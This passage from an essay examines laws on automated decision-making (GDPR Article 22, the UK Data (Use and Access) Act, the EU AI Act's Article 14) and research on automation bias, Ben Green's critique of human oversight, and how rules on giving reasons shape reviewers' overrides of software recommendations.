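In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new version would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, seemed to drop the change. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament still had no position four days later (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026), so the original Article 22 remains in force.

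Britain has already loosened its version of the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, lets organisations automate most decisions that significantly affect people. They must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", so it still counts as solely automated if an employee signs it without reading it. British courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling but don't have to follow it.

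The EU's AI Act addresses the reviewer's thinking more directly. Its Article 14 requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. For facial recognition and similar systems, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police and border guards if they consider it disproportionate, although a false match in police work put Angela Lipps in jail.

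Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left its wording unchanged but postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. For systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and law enforcement, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review notes. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it is now 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

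Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act focuses on AI providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A software company can warn a hospital that radiologists tend to over-rely on its product, but the hospital decides how many scans each radiologist has to read in an hour. Awareness of the bias is also a low standard, since wrong advice seems to have misled even the doctors in Pakistan who were trained to use AI.

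### Green's case against human oversight

Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and similar documents. Of these, 20 restrict decisions that are solely automated, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that they all rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms.

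Bans on solely automated decisions don't cover most of the disputed systems, such as bail scores, because a person already makes the final decision. Giving that person discretion often makes things worse, as the studies of overrides by bail judges suggest. "Meaningful" oversight usually means that the reviewer may override the system, understands it and considers all the relevant information. But explanations can make people trust wrong answers more, and training doesn't eliminate automation bias. Drawing on Bainbridge, Green adds that evaluating a machine's prediction can be harder than making one's own.

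Green argues that if people can't oversee algorithms, requiring them to do so does harm by making flawed systems look safe. Officials can praise an algorithm for being better than people, then answer critics by pointing out that a person checks it. Austria's public employment service, for example, praised its algorithm's objectivity and precision, but called it a mere "second opinion" when people raised concerns.

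The rules also move blame to whoever operates the system. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators and denied that facial recognition had failed, although he had admitted that the department's system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators should have done better, but the chief and his department's leaders had chosen to give them that system.

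Green also criticises the Wisconsin Supreme Court's reasoning in *Loomis*. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the risk score. Green argues that there is no reason to use a score that can't change any decisions. This objection is slightly unfair, since a score might properly affect some sentences but not this one. But the court's reassurance doesn't apply to cases where the score does change the sentence.

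Green would make agencies show in writing, before they use an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that the people using it make better decisions with it. Researchers would test whether it improves decisions, first with members of the public and then with the professionals who would use it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve its use, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve new surveillance technology. Green would let a trustworthy algorithm do most of the deciding when a decision needs little discretion, and would keep an untrustworthy one out of decisions that need a lot.

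### What a reviewer can still do

Most of Green's evidence concerns people deciding whether to trust a recommendation, but someone who contests a decision can give the reviewer new information. If Carla, the seasonal hotel worker, shows the bank that she catches up on her payments every June, the reviewer knows something the software may never have taken into account, as in the example of Professor Glotz's broken leg.

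Green objects that many people lack the time or knowledge to ask for a review, and that the harm may be done before they get one. He is right, and reviews should therefore be quick and easy, but his objections don't show that reviewers can't use what they learn. The child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, whom Green mentions as an exception, also had information besides the score, and they corrected many of its mistakes.

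Green's argument about legitimacy also applies to any other safeguard, including the public approval he proposes. He writes that even effective human oversight would do harm, because it would make unjust systems easier to defend. A police chief could deflect criticism by pointing to a city council vote at least as easily as by pointing to a careless detective.

Still, this reply doesn't refute Green's main recommendation, because an agency can give people a right to human review and also be required to show that its reviewers catch mistakes. Most of the laws he surveyed require a reviewer but no test of whether the reviewer is useful.

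### Ways to keep people thinking

Green accepts that better design could improve human oversight, though he calls how much an open question. Researchers have tried several approaches.

One way to reduce over-reliance on a machine's advice is to make people decide before they see it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two similar designs on 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). The designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

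Deciding first can also make people reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record their own findings first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They didn't take longer, but a caseworker who would otherwise accept the software's answer without opening the file would need more time.

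Software can also present evidence for and against each option without recommending one, and leave the verdict to people. This design is called evaluative AI. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested a milder version in which the AI still gave a verdict. In the study, 208 people assessed an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites and could open the two documents on which the AI had based each verdict. They rated these documents as the most useful source of information, whether or not the AI was right, but used them less when they also saw a written explanation.

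Having the documents in the same window probably helped. In earlier research that Warren and colleagues cite, people clicked on any of the linked sources only 22–28% of the time. People still over-relied less on answers with sources, perhaps because the sources looked credible.

Reading evidence takes time. When Warren and colleagues tried out the task without a time limit, people often read the documents and ignored the AI. They then allowed five minutes per claim and asked people whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research. Even five minutes per file is a lot for someone with hundreds of them. Removing the AI's prediction could also reduce accuracy, since a parole board that saw the facts about a prisoner but not his score might predict less well.

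Another approach is for the AI to stay silent when its advice is likely to be poor. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how people react to this. In their experiment, 455 people made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. They answered each question, saw the AI's response and could then change their answer. About half always got advice. The others were told that the AI would advise only when this was judged useful, and on two questions it replied "No advice available".

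Everyone got advice on the last two questions. Among the quarter of participants who rated their own financial skills highest, those who had earlier gone without advice on some questions accepted 53.3% of this advice, compared with 38.2% for those who had always received advice. Among everyone else, those who had gone without advice on some questions accepted slightly less, 68.1% compared with 73.4%, but this difference could be due to chance. The effect depended on how skilled people thought they were rather than on the accuracy of their own answers.

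Constant advice seems to have tired the self-rated experts. When their first answer was wrong, those who always got advice accepted 56.7% of it early on and 41.4% later. Among those whose AI sometimes gave no advice, acceptance rose from 60.6% to 67.2%. This second group also found dealing with the advice less demanding.

This isn't evidence that silence makes people think harder. All of the AI's advice was right, so the experiment couldn't measure over-reliance, and the silences may only have made confident people more willing to agree. The AI also chose at random when to stay silent, so people lost good advice. We can estimate when this is worthwhile for the self-rated experts. If they accept 67.2% of corrections from a sometimes silent AI and 41.4% from one that always advises, silence helps as long as the AI withholds less than this share of its corrections:

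1 − 41.4/67.2

This is about 38%, a rough estimate because it rests on only 182 answers and assumes that more frequent silence wouldn't change people's behaviour. An AI that mostly withheld bad advice could reasonably be silent more often.

Giving people an incentive to be right also helps, as Shaw and Nave found when they combined small rewards with feedback. Such rewards cost little, but an employer can only pay them if it finds out which decisions were right. Otherwise, people's only incentive may be to avoid blame, as with the bail judges facing re-election.

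### Who has to give reasons

An institution can also influence how people use a machine by choosing who has to explain their decisions. Some require written reasons only from people who depart from the machine's recommendation, but they could require them from everyone.

Suppose Nadia decides 20 applications for disability support a day. Software recommends granting or refusing each one and is wrong about two of the 20. Reading a file takes her four minutes and reveals whether the recommendation is right. Writing reasons takes 20 minutes. She cares enough about her work to give up 50 minutes to prevent one wrong decision.

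If nobody has to give reasons, she has a one in ten chance of preventing a mistake each time she reads a file. That chance is worth five minutes to her on average, and reading a file takes four, so she reads the files.

If she must give reasons only when she departs from the software, she has to write for 20 minutes each time she finds a mistake. Preventing a mistake is then worth only 30 minutes of her time, and reading a file is worth three minutes on average, so she stops reading the files and accepts every recommendation. The rule was meant to make her overrides more careful, but it has stopped her from looking for reasons to override.

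If the decision-maker must give reasons for every decision, she has to write for 20 minutes whatever she decides. It is then worth spending five minutes reading each file again, and she can hardly write proper reasons without reading it.

The rules also matter when the file leaves her unsure. Let *p* be her estimate of the probability that the recommendation is wrong. Overriding it prevents a mistake with probability *p* and causes one with probability 1 − *p*. If *v* is what preventing a mistake is worth to her and *c* is the extra cost of explaining an override, she overrides when

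*v*(2*p* − 1) > *c*

When everyone gives reasons, *c* is zero, so she overrides the software whenever she thinks it is probably wrong. When only those who override it give reasons, *v* is 50 and *c* is 20, so she overrides it only if *p*, her estimate of the chance that it is wrong, is above 70%.

Requiring Nadia to give reasons for every decision would take nearly her whole working day, since 20 explanations at 20 minutes each take 400 minutes. A quicker alternative is to ask for reasons in a random tenth of cases, chosen after she has decided and regardless of whether she agreed with the software.

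| Who gives reasons | Writing per day | How sure Nadia must be to override | Does reading the file pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 minutes | Over 50% | Yes |
| Those who depart from the software | 40 minutes if she overrides twice | Over 70% | No |
| Everyone | 400 minutes | Over 50% | Yes |
| A random tenth of all cases | 40 minutes on average | Over 50% | Yes |

Explaining a random sample of two decisions takes Nadia no more writing than explaining two overrides, and it doesn't discourage her from disagreeing. But the other 18 of the day's 20 applicants get no explanation, which matters if they want to challenge the decision.

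If reviewers have to give reasons only when they override the software, the fear of blame discourages overrides, as does the extra writing. Others can use a reviewer's explanation against her if her override turns out to be wrong, but if she wrongly agrees with the software, the file contains none of her reasoning to criticise. Requiring reasons for every decision makes her answerable in both cases.

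That advantage disappears if agreeing becomes easier to explain than disagreeing. A language model could draft a convincing paragraph in favour of each recommendation for Nadia to paste into the file, but she would still have to write her own reasons for an override. In practice, the office would again be demanding reasons only from people who override the software.

Requiring reasons only for overrides is sometimes sensible, and might have discouraged the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic study from acting on their weaker hunches. The rule suits narrow predictions by a well-tested system better than decisions about what someone deserves or needs, but even for those predictions it discourages good overrides along with bad ones. If staff stop reading files, the office also stops finding the software's mistakes, and the low override rate makes the software look better than it is.

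Nobody seems to have compared these rules in a proper trial. Allegheny County already requires written justification and a supervisor's approval for some overrides, and Green lists this among the measures researchers should evaluate.

### A human decision or a correct one

Someone who asks for a human decision may want a person to consider her case, or she may want the right answer and think a person is more likely to reach it. Article 22 of the GDPR mainly protects the first interest. A reviewer who hears her out and wrongly refuses her again has still provided human intervention. Other parts of the regulation deal with correctness by requiring organisations to use accurate data, and its introductory text asks them to use appropriate statistical methods and keep the risk of errors low.

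The two rights can conflict. If caseworkers are correct 80% of the time and software is correct 90% of the time, giving 1,000 people a human decision instead of the software's leads to about 100 more mistakes. The experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that letting caseworkers see the software's advice wouldn't necessarily remove the difference.

In 2020, the legal scholar Aziz Huq argued against a general right to a human decision and proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. Reuben Binns argued the same year that individual justice requires human judgement where a decision involves ethics and context. The two proposals are compatible if they cover different questions. For example, software might estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court, while a judge decides how much risk justifies jailing someone who hasn't been convicted.

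Humans decided the sub-postmasters' cases but decided them wrongly. Susienka's defendant, if software sentenced him correctly, would instead object that no judge took responsibility for the sentence.
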